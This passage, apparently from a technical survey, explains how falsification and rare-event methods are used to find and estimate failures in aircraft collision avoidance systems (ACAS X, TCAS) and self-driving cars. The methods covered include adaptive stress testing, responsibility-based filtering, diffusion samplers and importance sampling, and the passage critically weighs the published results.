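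Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with random testing on the two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same time on a laptop. Random testing found no NMACs at any of the time limits they tried, while the tree search found more as the limit increased. The comparison may understate how well random testing does in ordinary practice, because both methods were limited to the same 100 starting points. At 1.74 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, 200,000 random encounters with a new starting point each time would produce about 35. That rate is only a rough guide, because it comes from a later prototype and may reflect other simulator settings, but it suggests that random testing could have found some NMACs with a different set-up.

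Moss and colleagues later found a far larger gap between the methods when they tested a trajectory predictor, the part of a flight management system that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They varied the waypoints and winds on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and counted a failure when the length of a predicted turn didn't match its angle and radius. In 5,000 runs each, adaptive stress testing found 4,394 failures, random testing found five, and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits its sampling distribution to the best runs, found 24. But once the tree search in adaptive stress testing had found a failure, it spent many of its remaining runs on small variations of it, and many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. The engineers may therefore have learned about only a handful of faults. The predictor had no failures on 5,000 routes sampled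 from the developers' database of published airways, so the faults may seldom matter on the routes that aircraft normally fly.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Before replacing TCAS, the FAA also needed to know whether ACAS X would fail in any situation that TCAS handled safely. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues adapted the search to look for such cases. They ran two copies of the simulator in parallel with the same starting positions and seeds, equipping the aircraft with ACAS X in one copy and TCAS in the other.

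The program receives R if the ACAS X run ends in an NMAC, and −d otherwise, where d is the miss distance. The signs are reversed for the TCAS run, so the program receives −R for an NMAC and d otherwise. If ACAS X fails while the TCAS aircraft pass 800 feet apart, these terms sum to R + 800. If both systems fail, they sum to 0. The reward still includes the log-likelihoods of both paths, so the search favours probable disturbances.

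The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The same seeds produce identical manoeuvres in the two copies only until the systems give different advice. After that, the aircraft are in different positions and their manoeuvres can differ. Some of the difference in outcome may therefore come from the pilots' later flying rather than the advice.

The testers also added a heavy penalty for cases in which pilots accelerate hard against an advisory, because the ACAS X team already knew about these and wanted to see more interesting ones. They kept the ten best paths from each search instead of one. Each search took three hours on a single processor, so the 2,700 starting points took 8,100 processor-hours. The testers then repeated the experiment with the two systems' roles reversed.

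| | ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | TCAS fails, ACAS X does not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points searched | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Paths kept | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Paths with an NMAC | 28 | 39 |
| Starting points behind those paths | 10 | 22 |

The number of starting points is the better measure, because ten paths from the same search can be close variations. If each system were equally likely to be the one that fails, a split as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about one time in 20. The result agrees with the large random simulations in which ACAS X was safer. Those simulations are still needed to measure how much safer it is, because these counts, like the 18%, depend on how long the search runs.

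The individual cases were more informative than the totals. In one, two aircraft were converging vertically, each climbing or descending at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both pilots to level off, but they couldn't do so before the aircraft crossed in altitude. ACAS X then issued a stronger advisory in the original direction, which brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no resolution advisory, and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues attribute failures like this partly to ACAS X's tendency to alert late, which is also how it avoids many unnecessary alerts.

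TCAS failed when two aircraft approached almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. Its first advisories came just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them reduced the separation. TCAS then reversed the advisories, but because the pilots again needed time to respond, the aircraft crossed a second time and then a third, when the NMAC occurred. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept its original advisories. A likely reason is its better tracking of the other aircraft's vertical speed, which both systems must estimate from altitude reports in 25-foot steps.

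The densities were not always a good guide to which failures mattered, because they covered only what the pilots did after the encounter began. Experts had to judge how plausible the beginning was. The most likely of the published cases in which only ACAS X failed had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, but one aircraft in that encounter was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, which the analysts judged very rare in real operations. In another case, they couldn't tell whether aircraft would ever reach the starting positions.

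### Certification and use

RTCA, which writes technical standards for US aviation, accepted ACAS X on 20 September 2018. Lee and colleagues state that their stress test results contributed to the certification case, but these were only part of the evidence. The FAA also had results from random simulations, including one with 75 million encounters. Other researchers had applied formal verification to core parts of the system, usually with simplified models of aircraft and pilots.

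Airlines were slow to adopt ACAS X. The FAA's standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II designs in March 2022. But no manufacturer had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit by September 2023, according to the FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023). The International Civil Aviation Organization added ACAS Xa to its standards in November 2022, and European regulators approved it in March 2025. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that ACAS Xa is now in service and replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft.

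A real collision has since shown how much depends on designers' deliberate choices. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident partly to failures of airspace design and oversight. The airliner's TCAS II gave its crew a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no resolution advisory. TCAS II suppresses resolution advisories below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending, to avoid excessive nuisance alerts.

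The system had worked as its designers intended. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, presented the NTSB's simulations of the same flight with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa issued the traffic advisory eight seconds earlier, but it has the same altitude limits, so it still would not have issued an instruction to climb or descend. Lowering the limit to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) by more than 90%. A stress test can find encounters in which such a limit leads to an NMAC, but somebody still has to decide how many extra alerts are worth accepting to prevent those encounters.

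### Pilots who respond late

The stress tests of ACAS X assumed that every pilot obeys every advisory perfectly after a fixed delay. In a study for the NLR, Stroeve instead varied how quickly and how strongly the pilots responded, and in some versions they ignored advisories altogether. He simulated four sets of 50,000 encounters between pairs of airliners that would come within NMAC range if nobody intervened. The aircraft flew straight in one set, and in the others they turned, changed vertical speed, or did both.

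Pilot performance usually contributed more to the remaining NMACs than any other factor, and it mattered much more than whether the aircraft carried TCAS II or ACAS Xa. The aircraft's flight paths usually ranked second, and sensor errors mostly ranked last.

A pilot who responds late can be more dangerous than one who doesn't respond at all. In one encounter with ACAS Xa, two descending aircraft passed with 659 feet of vertical separation when both pilots responded in the standard way. When one pilot ignored the advisories, ACAS Xa adjusted its advice to the other pilot, and the separation was 450 feet. When the same pilot responded slowly, the encounter ended in an NMAC. ACAS Xa had first advised the slow pilot to level off. By the time the pilot began leveling off, ACAS Xa had reversed its advice, directing the slow pilot to descend and the other to climb. The slow pilot was still leveling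 off while the other aircraft climbed.

Lee and colleagues' search could not have found this failure because pilots in the simulator always responded in five seconds to the first advisory and three seconds to later ones. The search could vary how they flew before an advisory and how they turned afterwards, but not how quickly they responded. Its "most likely" failures are therefore the most likely ones for pilots who respond perfectly. The method could handle slow pilots if the simulator drew the delay at random, and Lee and colleagues mention random pilot responses as a possible extension. Testers would then need a realistic distribution of delays, which is probably harder to obtain than data on ordinary flying because resolution advisories are uncommon.

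Stroeve's ranking is also limited because the encounter sets don't reflect how often each kind of encounter occurs in real traffic, and the size of the pilots' contribution depends heavily on which model of pilot behaviour Stroeve used. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but fixed response times still seem unlikely to be a safe simplification for either system.

Stroeve also questions how ACAS X's validators handled altimeter errors. They usually simulated an encounter without errors and then added a random error to the final vertical separation. Stroeve simulated the errors during the encounter, where they can change the advisory. For encounters with horizontal turns, this raised the estimated NMAC probability by 63% for ACAS Xa but only 5.6% for TCAS II. When the aircraft changed vertical speed without turning, the increases were 20% and 8%. Stroeve suggests that the designers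 may have tuned ACAS Xa too closely to simulations that used the simpler method.

The stress tests would not have exposed that problem either, because their simulated sensors made no errors. Their starting positions and pilot manoeuvres also came from Lincoln Laboratory's model. Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the stress-testing papers, had helped to develop ACAS X. Stroeve argues that regulators should approve such systems using different models of pilots and sensors from the ones that guided the design. Adaptive stress testing could use the same search program with a simulator built on those different models, because the program only needs to set the simulator's random seeds and read back three numbers.

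## Adaptive stress testing of a self-driving car at a pedestrian crossing

The stress tests of ACAS X used a model of pilots' manoeuvres built from radar records. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, but without comparable data on pedestrians. They chose a simple case, a single car approaching a crossing, and set the probabilities of the pedestrians' movements by hand.

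### The crossing and the reward

The car drives at 25 miles per hour along a two-lane neighbourhood street with no other traffic. Its software is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that keeps a car a safe distance behind the vehicle in front. Koren and colleagues changed the formula so that it treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. Someone crossing the street barely moves along it, so the car brakes to a stop.

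At each time step, the search sets six numbers for each pedestrian. Two are the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the other four are errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The base distribution is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for all six, so the average pedestrian walks in a straight line at constant speed and the average measurement is correct. Any collision counts as a failure.

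In all three scenarios, pedestrians start out walking at 1.4 metres per second. In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane. In scenario 2, the pedestrian starts 4 metres from it. Scenario 3 has two pedestrians, who start on opposite sides, 2 metres and 5 metres from the middle of the lane, and walk towards each other.

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step until the run ends | −ln(1 + M) |
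| The run ends in a collision | 0 |
| The run ends without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian |

M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average. For six independent numbers, it is the square root of (x₁/σ₁)² + … + (x₆/σ₆)². The fixed penalty of 10,000 removes the scaling problem that affected the ACAS X reward. The lowest-scoring collision path in the published results scores −161, far above the score of any harmless run.

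Replacing the log-likelihood with −ln(1 + M) can change which failure ranks as most likely. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus M²/2. Ten steps at one standard deviation therefore lower the log-density by 5, while one step at ten standard deviations lowers it by 50, which makes the single large disturbance about 10¹⁹ times less probable. The reward reverses this order, because it subtracts 6.9 points for the ten small disturbances and only 2.4 for the large one. The "most likely" failure in these experiments is the one with the best score, which need not be the one with the highest probability under the base distribution.

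### Tree search against deep reinforcement learning

Koren and colleagues compared the tree search from the ACAS X tests with *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. The network receives the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car, and outputs the centre of a Gaussian from which the program draws the next disturbances. After each batch of runs, the program adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to higher rewards more likely.

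The network can learn to change one number slightly and leave the others at zero. The tree search picks a random seed that sets all the numbers together, so it can't steer one pedestrian without disturbing the other pedestrian and the sensors. The table gives each method's best score and the number of simulator steps it needed. The middle column shows what the tree search's path would have scored without its sensor noise.

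| Scenario | Tree search: steps | Tree search: score | Score without noise | Deep reinforcement learning: steps | Deep reinforcement learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep reinforcement learning found the better-scoring collision every time, even after allowing for the noise. Its advantage in number of steps is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% of the tree search's steps, but in scenario 2 it needed 43%. Both percentages use the tree search's average multiplied by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search reached a collision after about 4.9 million steps in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16.1 million in scenario 3. Compared with a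 single tree search, deep reinforcement learning needed about a sixth as many steps in scenario 1 and a sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but about 43 times as many in scenario 2.

### The flaw that the search exploited

The score of −1.7 in scenario 2 means the collision needed almost no disturbance. The pedestrian walks steadily towards the road, steps off the kerb and gets hit. The car ignores anyone who isn't yet in the road, so it starts braking too late. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's monitored area beyond the kerb.

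The researchers say in the paper that they knew beforehand the driving model was unsafe. They wanted to show that adaptive stress testing could make a driving program behave badly. The experiment shows this, but it doesn't establish that the search works better than inspecting the program. An engineer who read the rule about "the closest pedestrian in the road" could have predicted the crash, and a single run with every disturbance set to zero would probably have produced it. The comparison also left out random testing, which might have done well in scenario 2.

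Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck. Adaptive stress testing found noise sequences that led to simulated collisions when the truck merged or another vehicle cut in. Random testing found no collisions in those manoeuvres.

### Collisions that no car could avoid

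Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collisions in scenarios 1 and 3. In the path that tree search found for scenario 1, the pedestrian slows almost to a stop and then turns sharply into the car. This counts as a failure because failure was defined as any collision, but it teaches an engineer nothing about how to improve the car.

Corso, Du and colleagues narrowed the definition in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) by using *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of driving rules that assigns responsibility for a crash. RSS defines minimum safe distances ahead and to the side. With their settings, a car travelling at v metres per second that reacts instantly and brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity (g) needs v²/(2 × 0.7g) metres to stop, or about 9 metres at 25 miles per hour. A situation is dangerous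 when both distances are too short. The car must then brake at 0.7g if the distance ahead was the last to become unsafe, but only has to avoid drifting towards the pedestrian if the sideways distance was.

A collision then counts as a failure only if the car broke these rules for more than a set share of the run. That share also replaces distance in the penalty for harmless runs. The researchers trained one search with the old reward and one with the new, drew 1,000 runs from each, and kept those that ended in a collision. With the old reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new one, the car broke the rules at some point in every run kept, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

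The rules are lenient about how a car behaves before the danger starts. Suppose a child is standing at the kerb and steps out when the car is 8 metres away. The distance ahead was already too short, so the sideways distance is the last to become unsafe. Under the rules, a car that held its lane at full speed is therefore blameless, even though a careful driver would have slowed down on seeing the child.

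Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the car with such a driver directly. They replay each collision with the other vehicle's path unchanged, but let a driver model control the speed of the car under test. The model represents a "careful and competent" driver, a standard from a United Nations regulation. If the model avoids the crash, they hold the car responsible. By this test, the car was responsible for 88.7% of the collisions that their method produced, compared with 7.3%, 21.1% and 44.8% for three other generators.

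These percentages depend on the model of a careful driver. Two alternative models gave 79.7% and 97.1% instead of 88.7%, and the car was responsible under all three models in 73.8% of cases. The driver in the main model can brake but not steer, which may be why the share fell to 57.5% on roundabouts. The main model also covers only collisions between vehicles, so it can't yet be used to assign blame at a pedestrian crossing.

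The share of avoidable collisions also depends on the system driving the car. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write crash scenarios, reports that 39.8% of collisions were avoidable when a simulator's built-in autopilot drove the car, and 84.1% when a learned driving program did. A high share therefore doesn't show that a search method is good unless the methods it is compared with were tested on the same driving system.

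Filtering by blame can also discard useful cases. In *Dynasto* (2026), Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues exclude every collision in which the other car cut in or braked at less than a safe distance. Real drivers do this, and a good self-driving car could sometimes still avoid the crash. Replaying the encounter with a careful driver seems the better test, because it keeps collisions the car could have prevented even when someone else was at fault.

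### Searching without a distance signal

Testers can easily measure the distance to the nearest pedestrian, but some failures have no comparable measure to guide the search. Without one, the remaining reward can lead the search away from failure, because it favours ordinary disturbances and a good car fails only after unusual ones. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tried Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a player must complete many steps before scoring.

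Go-Explore keeps a pool of points that earlier runs have reached. It picks one, favouring points with promising scores and those it has seldom visited. It then replays the disturbances that led there and continues with random disturbances. The researchers identified each point only by its time step and latest disturbance, rounded off, so that they could treat the simulator as a black box, but this means two very different situations can count as the same point.

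They tested three versions of the crossing, with the same number of runs for each method.

| Version | Distance signal | Pedestrian's start | Steps | Tree search | Deep reinforcement learning | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m from the lane's middle | 50 | Found a collision | Found the likeliest collision | Found a collision |
| Medium | No | 6 m | 50 | Found the likeliest collision | Found none | Found a collision |
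| Hard | No | 6 m | 100, each half as long | Found none | Found none | Found a collision |

The method that performed best with a distance signal was the first to fail when that signal was removed. Go-Explore was the only method that found a collision in the longer sequence. In cases where other methods also found a collision, Go-Explore's was less likely to occur than theirs.

A second stage improved every collision the searches had found. It trains a neural network to look for more likely variations of a known collision path, starting from the last step, then from the step before that, and so on back to the start. In the easy version, this brought the results of tree search and deep reinforcement learning close to the best possible score. But the second stage used batches ten times as large as those in the original search, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra computation.

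### The same failure again and again

A search that maximises a score tends to keep finding similar failures once it has found one that scores well. Corso and colleagues saw this in a test with two cars and two pedestrians, where a failure meant the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They used the tree search to find 25 failures, and in all 25 the lead car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

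They then added a bonus for failures whose paths differed from those already found. To compare two paths, the program cuts each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of corresponding segments.

| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| The car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
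| The second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two faults that the original search had missed, but the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues left it to future work to combine the bonus with the responsibility rules.

A bonus for variety doesn't show how common each type of failure is. For that, testers need samples from the *failure distribution*, which is the base distribution restricted to sequences that end in failure. In the invented left-turn example from the first section, 71% of such samples would be cyclist crashes and 29% red-light crashes.

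In 2020, Corso and colleagues showed how to draw these samples when the probability of eventually failing is known for every state of the simulation. At each step, the program picks a disturbance with a chance proportional to its ordinary probability times the failure probability of the state it leads to. Suppose a car has a 99% probability of carrying on normally, which leads to a state with a 0.1% chance of a crash, and a 1% probability of suddenly accelerating, which leads to a state with a 50% chance. The products are 0.00099 and 0.005, so the program picks acceleration 83% of the time. The failure probabilities are difficult to calculate. With positions and speeds rounded to 15 values each, one car has 900 possible states and two have 810,000, so larger scenes need approximations.

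More recent methods learn the failure distribution with a *diffusion model*, a kind of neural network, used in many image generators, that turns random noise into a realistic sample in small steps. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train one to produce disturbance sequences with a specified robustness in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*.

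1. The program draws sequences from the base distribution, simulates them, and trains the model on the sequences and their robustness.
2. It asks the model for sequences closer to failure and simulates those.
3. It lowers the cutoff so that only the best part of the new batch passes, usually half, and retrains the model on every sequence so far that meets the cutoff.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the cutoff reaches failure.

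To check the results, the researchers collected 1,000 failures of each system by random testing. For a simulated moon lander, this took two billion runs, or 520 days of computing on one processor core. *Coverage* is the share of these reference failures that have a generated failure nearby.

| System | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: adaptive stress testing | Share of samples that fail: diffusion | Share that fail: adaptive stress testing |
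|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 0.876 | 0.031 | 0.667 | 0.912 |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 0.981 | 0.002 | 0.687 | 0.410 |

Adaptive stress testing's low coverage is expected, given its aim, but it means a tester who relies on this method alone sees little of the range.

Coverage was more uneven in a driving test. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car at a four-way junction with another vehicle arriving from one of four directions. When the other vehicle came from the south, random testing found 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs. About 21% of the diffusion model's samples from that direction were collisions, and they covered 80% of the range. When the vehicle came from the west, fewer than 1% of the samples were collisions, and they covered only 43% of the range. Without the random-test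 results for comparison, a tester would not have known that the samples missed more than half of the range.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each direction. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that a single model trained on all four directions missed some types of failure, so separate models can be necessary. Testers therefore have to divide up the situations in advance, and the samples won't include any kind of situation they leave out.

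A large collection of failures also needs sorting before engineers can use it. Humeniuk and colleagues describe each collision as a series of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, collides", and group similar series automatically. This reduced about 200 failures per driving program to about 12 types. Warner and colleagues grouped the truck's failures statistically and identified the moments when sensor noise most affected the outcome.

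### Is a likely failure a relevant one?

All these methods rely on the base distribution to separate failures that matter from freak events. For the crossing, Koren and colleagues used a Gaussian and chose its widths themselves. They set the variance of a pedestrian's acceleration across the road to 0.1, a standard deviation of about 0.32 metres per second squared. People notice a car and stop within a second every day, which takes a deceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared. With steps of a tenth of a second, the Gaussian makes this about 10⁴² times less probable than walking on.

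The model also draws each step independently of the others and of the car's position, so its typical pedestrian does not react to the car. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could depend on the pedestrian's attention and the car's position. Sensor errors are also independent from step to step, whereas a real detector may miss someone for a whole second.

If the researchers had made sensor errors much more likely and changes of pace rarer, the search would have favoured collisions caused by bad measurements, and the obvious remedy would have been better sensors. The junction experiment has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise "to ensure a reasonable failure rate", so their figure of one collision in about 690,000 runs from the south depends on that setting and is weak evidence about real sensors.

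The collision in scenario 2 is relevant regardless of these numbers because it needs almost no disturbance. It would rank near the top under any base distribution in which people usually walk steadily across a road. That reason doesn't apply to the sharp turn into the car in scenario 1. Testers without good data could repeat a search with several plausible base distributions and start with the failures that rank highly in all of them.

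## Estimating crash rates in simulated highway driving

A steered search finds collisions far more often than they occur on the road, so counting them doesn't give a crash rate. *Importance sampling* corrects the count by reweighting the results. O'Kelly and colleagues applied it to highway driving in 2018, and later teams have reported much larger reductions in the amount of simulation needed.

### Correcting for a biased search

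Let p(x) be the probability of a disturbance sequence x under the base distribution. The tester draws sequences from a different distribution, q(x), called the *proposal*. The failure probability F is the sum of p(x) over all failing sequences, and multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

F = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)], summed over the failing sequences.

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from q, where a failed run counts as its *weight*, w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and any other run counts as zero. The tester estimates this average by adding up the weights of the failed runs and dividing by the total number of runs. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions would equal F, as long as q gives a nonzero probability to every failing sequence that p allows.

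In the hypothetical left-turn example from the first section, suppose the proposal makes each type of crash far more common, as in this table.

| Crash | Probability in ordinary traffic | Probability in testing | Weight | Expected crashes in 1,000 runs | Expected total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 0.01 in a million | 0.1% | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Red light | 4 in a million | 10% | 0.00004 | 100 | 0.004 |
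| Cyclist, 20 versions | 0.5 in a million each | 1% each | 0.00005 | 200 | 0.01 |

The total weight is 0.01401, and dividing by 1,000 gives 14.01 in a million, the correct rate. The standard error of this estimate is about 5%. Random testing would need about 30 million runs to be as precise.

The ideal proposal would draw only failing sequences, in proportion to their ordinary probabilities, so that q(x) = p(x)/F. Every weight would then equal F, and a single run would give the exact answer. Writing this proposal down requires already knowing F and which sequences fail, so practical methods can only approximate it. It is the same failure distribution that the diffusion models in the previous section were trained to approximate.

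### Traffic on Interstate 80

O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, where the US Department of Transportation had recorded traffic on video. They trained several neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers, using a separate network to distinguish imitated driving from real driving. They then used the differences between the imitators to define a probability distribution over driving styles. Each style is a list of 404 numbers, the weights in the last layer of the imitating network.

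Each run draws a driving style for the five surrounding cars and the starting positions, angles and speeds of all the cars. The researchers chose the ranges for these starting conditions, so only part of the base distribution came from the recordings.

The study tested two driving systems as black boxes. One used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The other was an *end-to-end* system, in which a neural network turned camera images directly into steering commands and a separate lidar-based network controlled the throttle. Rendering realistic images for the camera made this system's runs about 15 times slower.

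The safety measure was the shortest *time-to-collision* in each run. Time-to-collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The researchers measured distance from the centre of the tested car, so the value stays above zero even in a crash. They estimated how often a run's shortest time-to-collision fell below thresholds between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds.

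This only approximates a crash rate. In the researchers' example videos, two runs have a value of 0.23 seconds but only one of them ends in a crash, and another run crashes with a value of 0.56 seconds. Sideswipes give the lowest values because a car's sides are closer to its centre than its bumpers are, so the lowest thresholds favour sideswipes over front and rear collisions.

### The cross-entropy method

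O'Kelly and colleagues used the *cross-entropy method* to find a good proposal. This method shifts the proposal towards dangerous scenarios in stages. The steps for the lidar system were as follows.

1. Draw 5,000 sets of traffic conditions from the current proposal and simulate them.
2. Keep the worst 1%, which are the 50 runs with the shortest time-to-collision.
3. Weight each of these runs by its ordinary probability divided by its probability under the current proposal.
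4. Refit the proposal to the weighted runs, blending 80% of the new fit with 20% of the old proposal.
5. Repeat for 100 rounds.

The stages are necessary because an event that occurs about once in 80,000 runs will rarely appear in a batch of 5,000 ordinary runs. But every batch has a worst 1%, and refitting the proposal to those runs makes the next batch's worst 1% more dangerous. The weights in the third step keep the proposal close to dangers that occur in ordinary traffic, so it doesn't drift towards the most extreme conditions.

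The researchers then drew 100,000 new runs from the best proposal and calculated the weighted estimate. Under this learned proposal, the tested car was boxed in, the cars behind it were 20% faster, and the other drivers changed lanes and braked hard more often.

The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events per run as random testing, with the largest gains for the rarest events. Precision improved less. The table shows estimates for the lidar system, in events per million runs, with standard errors.

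| Time-to-collision below | Random, 1.3 million runs | Random, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 14 | 20 ± 9 |
| 0.15 s | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Halving a standard error takes four times as many random runs. At 0.15 seconds, the cross-entropy method was therefore about as precise as random testing with four times as many runs, but at 0.20 seconds it was no better than random testing.

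These comparisons also leave out the 500,000 runs that the method used to learn the proposal. If the researchers had spent all 600,000 runs on random testing, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy method. Learning took fewer runs for the camera system, at 20,000 for a 50,000-run estimate. For that system, the method seems to have saved more runs at the rarest threshold than learning used, if its estimate is right. The method makes most sense for events much rarer than these, or when testers can reuse a proposal on several versions of a car.

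### Training traffic only on critical moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports much larger savings. Its simulated traffic follows the distributions of human manoeuvres in large driving datasets collected at the University of Michigan. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding car changes lane or takes one of 31 acceleration levels.

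The researchers change these distributions only at critical moments, when a formula based on positions and speeds indicates that a crash is possible within about a second. The formula also identifies the most dangerous nearby car and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability that the car makes that manoeuvre.

Suppose human drivers would make the manoeuvre once in 1,000 such moments, and the network raises this to once in 10. The weight of the run is multiplied by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 if the car makes the manoeuvre, and by 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 if it doesn't. The two probabilities are equal at all other moments, so although a run may last for thousands of steps, only a few of them change its weight.

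The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reducing the variance of the crash estimate. Ordinary training failed because almost all the data came from time steps when nothing dangerous could happen. They removed those time steps and linked the critical ones together, a technique they call dense reinforcement learning. For a two-lane highway, this discarded 99.8% of the time steps.

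In that test, the car drove 400 metres per run. It crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs in ordinary traffic and in 3.2 of every 1,000 in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. Estimating the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence, required 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in the trained traffic, a reduction by a factor of about 2,100. That factor would have been close to 20,000 if every crash had carried the same weight, so the uneven weights meant the method needed almost ten times as many runs.

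| Test | Runs needed in ordinary traffic | Runs needed in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

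The highway result is well supported because the researchers also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. The two methods' estimates of the overall crash rate and the rates of different crash types matched within the precision of the tests. The trained traffic also worked on a second driving program without retraining.

The track results need more caution. A Lincoln saloon drove on an empty track while a computer simulated the traffic around it. The original traffic model would have required about 10,000 laps, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler one. The car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests didn't cover its ability to detect them. The tests show that the method can work with a physical car, but they don't measure the car's crash rate on real roads.

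Crash rates have been harder to estimate for commercial software. Warner and colleagues found no collisions in 2,000 random simulations of their self-driving truck, which shows only that the rate was probably below 0.15% under their noise model. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and diffusion sampling in 3.1%. But the noise in the stress-test collisions was far less probable than in the diffusion collisions, with an average log-density about 1,400 lower. Collisions that improbable would add almost nothing to a crash rate, however many a search finds. Warner and colleagues didn't estimate the truck's crash rate.

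### Slow simulators and long sequences

When each run takes a lot of computing time, testers can fit a faster approximation to the system and calculate the failure probability from that. Moss and colleagues applied their version, *Bayesian safety validation*, to the first section's runway detector, whose failures depend on the aircraft's approach angle and distance.

The program fits a smooth map of failure probability to the results so far, with a measure of uncertainty at each point. In each round, it tests three new points: one where the uncertainty is greatest, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside a predicted failure region. The first two choices favour conditions that are common in ordinary flight, though less so as testing continues. At the end, the program divides the map into a grid of 500 by 500 points. It takes the points where it predicts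 failure and adds up their probabilities of occurring in ordinary flight.

After 999 tests, the program had found 571 failures, where random testing would have found about six. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% and had settled after just over 400 tests. The developers are using the method to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. The method's main limitation is the size of the grid. With five conditions instead of two, the same spacing would require about 31 trillion points, so larger problems need a different way to add up the probabilities.

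Long sequences of disturbances need another approach. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes a neural network trained to choose the distribution of the next disturbance based on the current state of the simulation. In tests on a controller for balancing a pendulum, the network learned to push left when the pendulum leaned left and right when it leaned right, which a proposal that ignores the state can't do.

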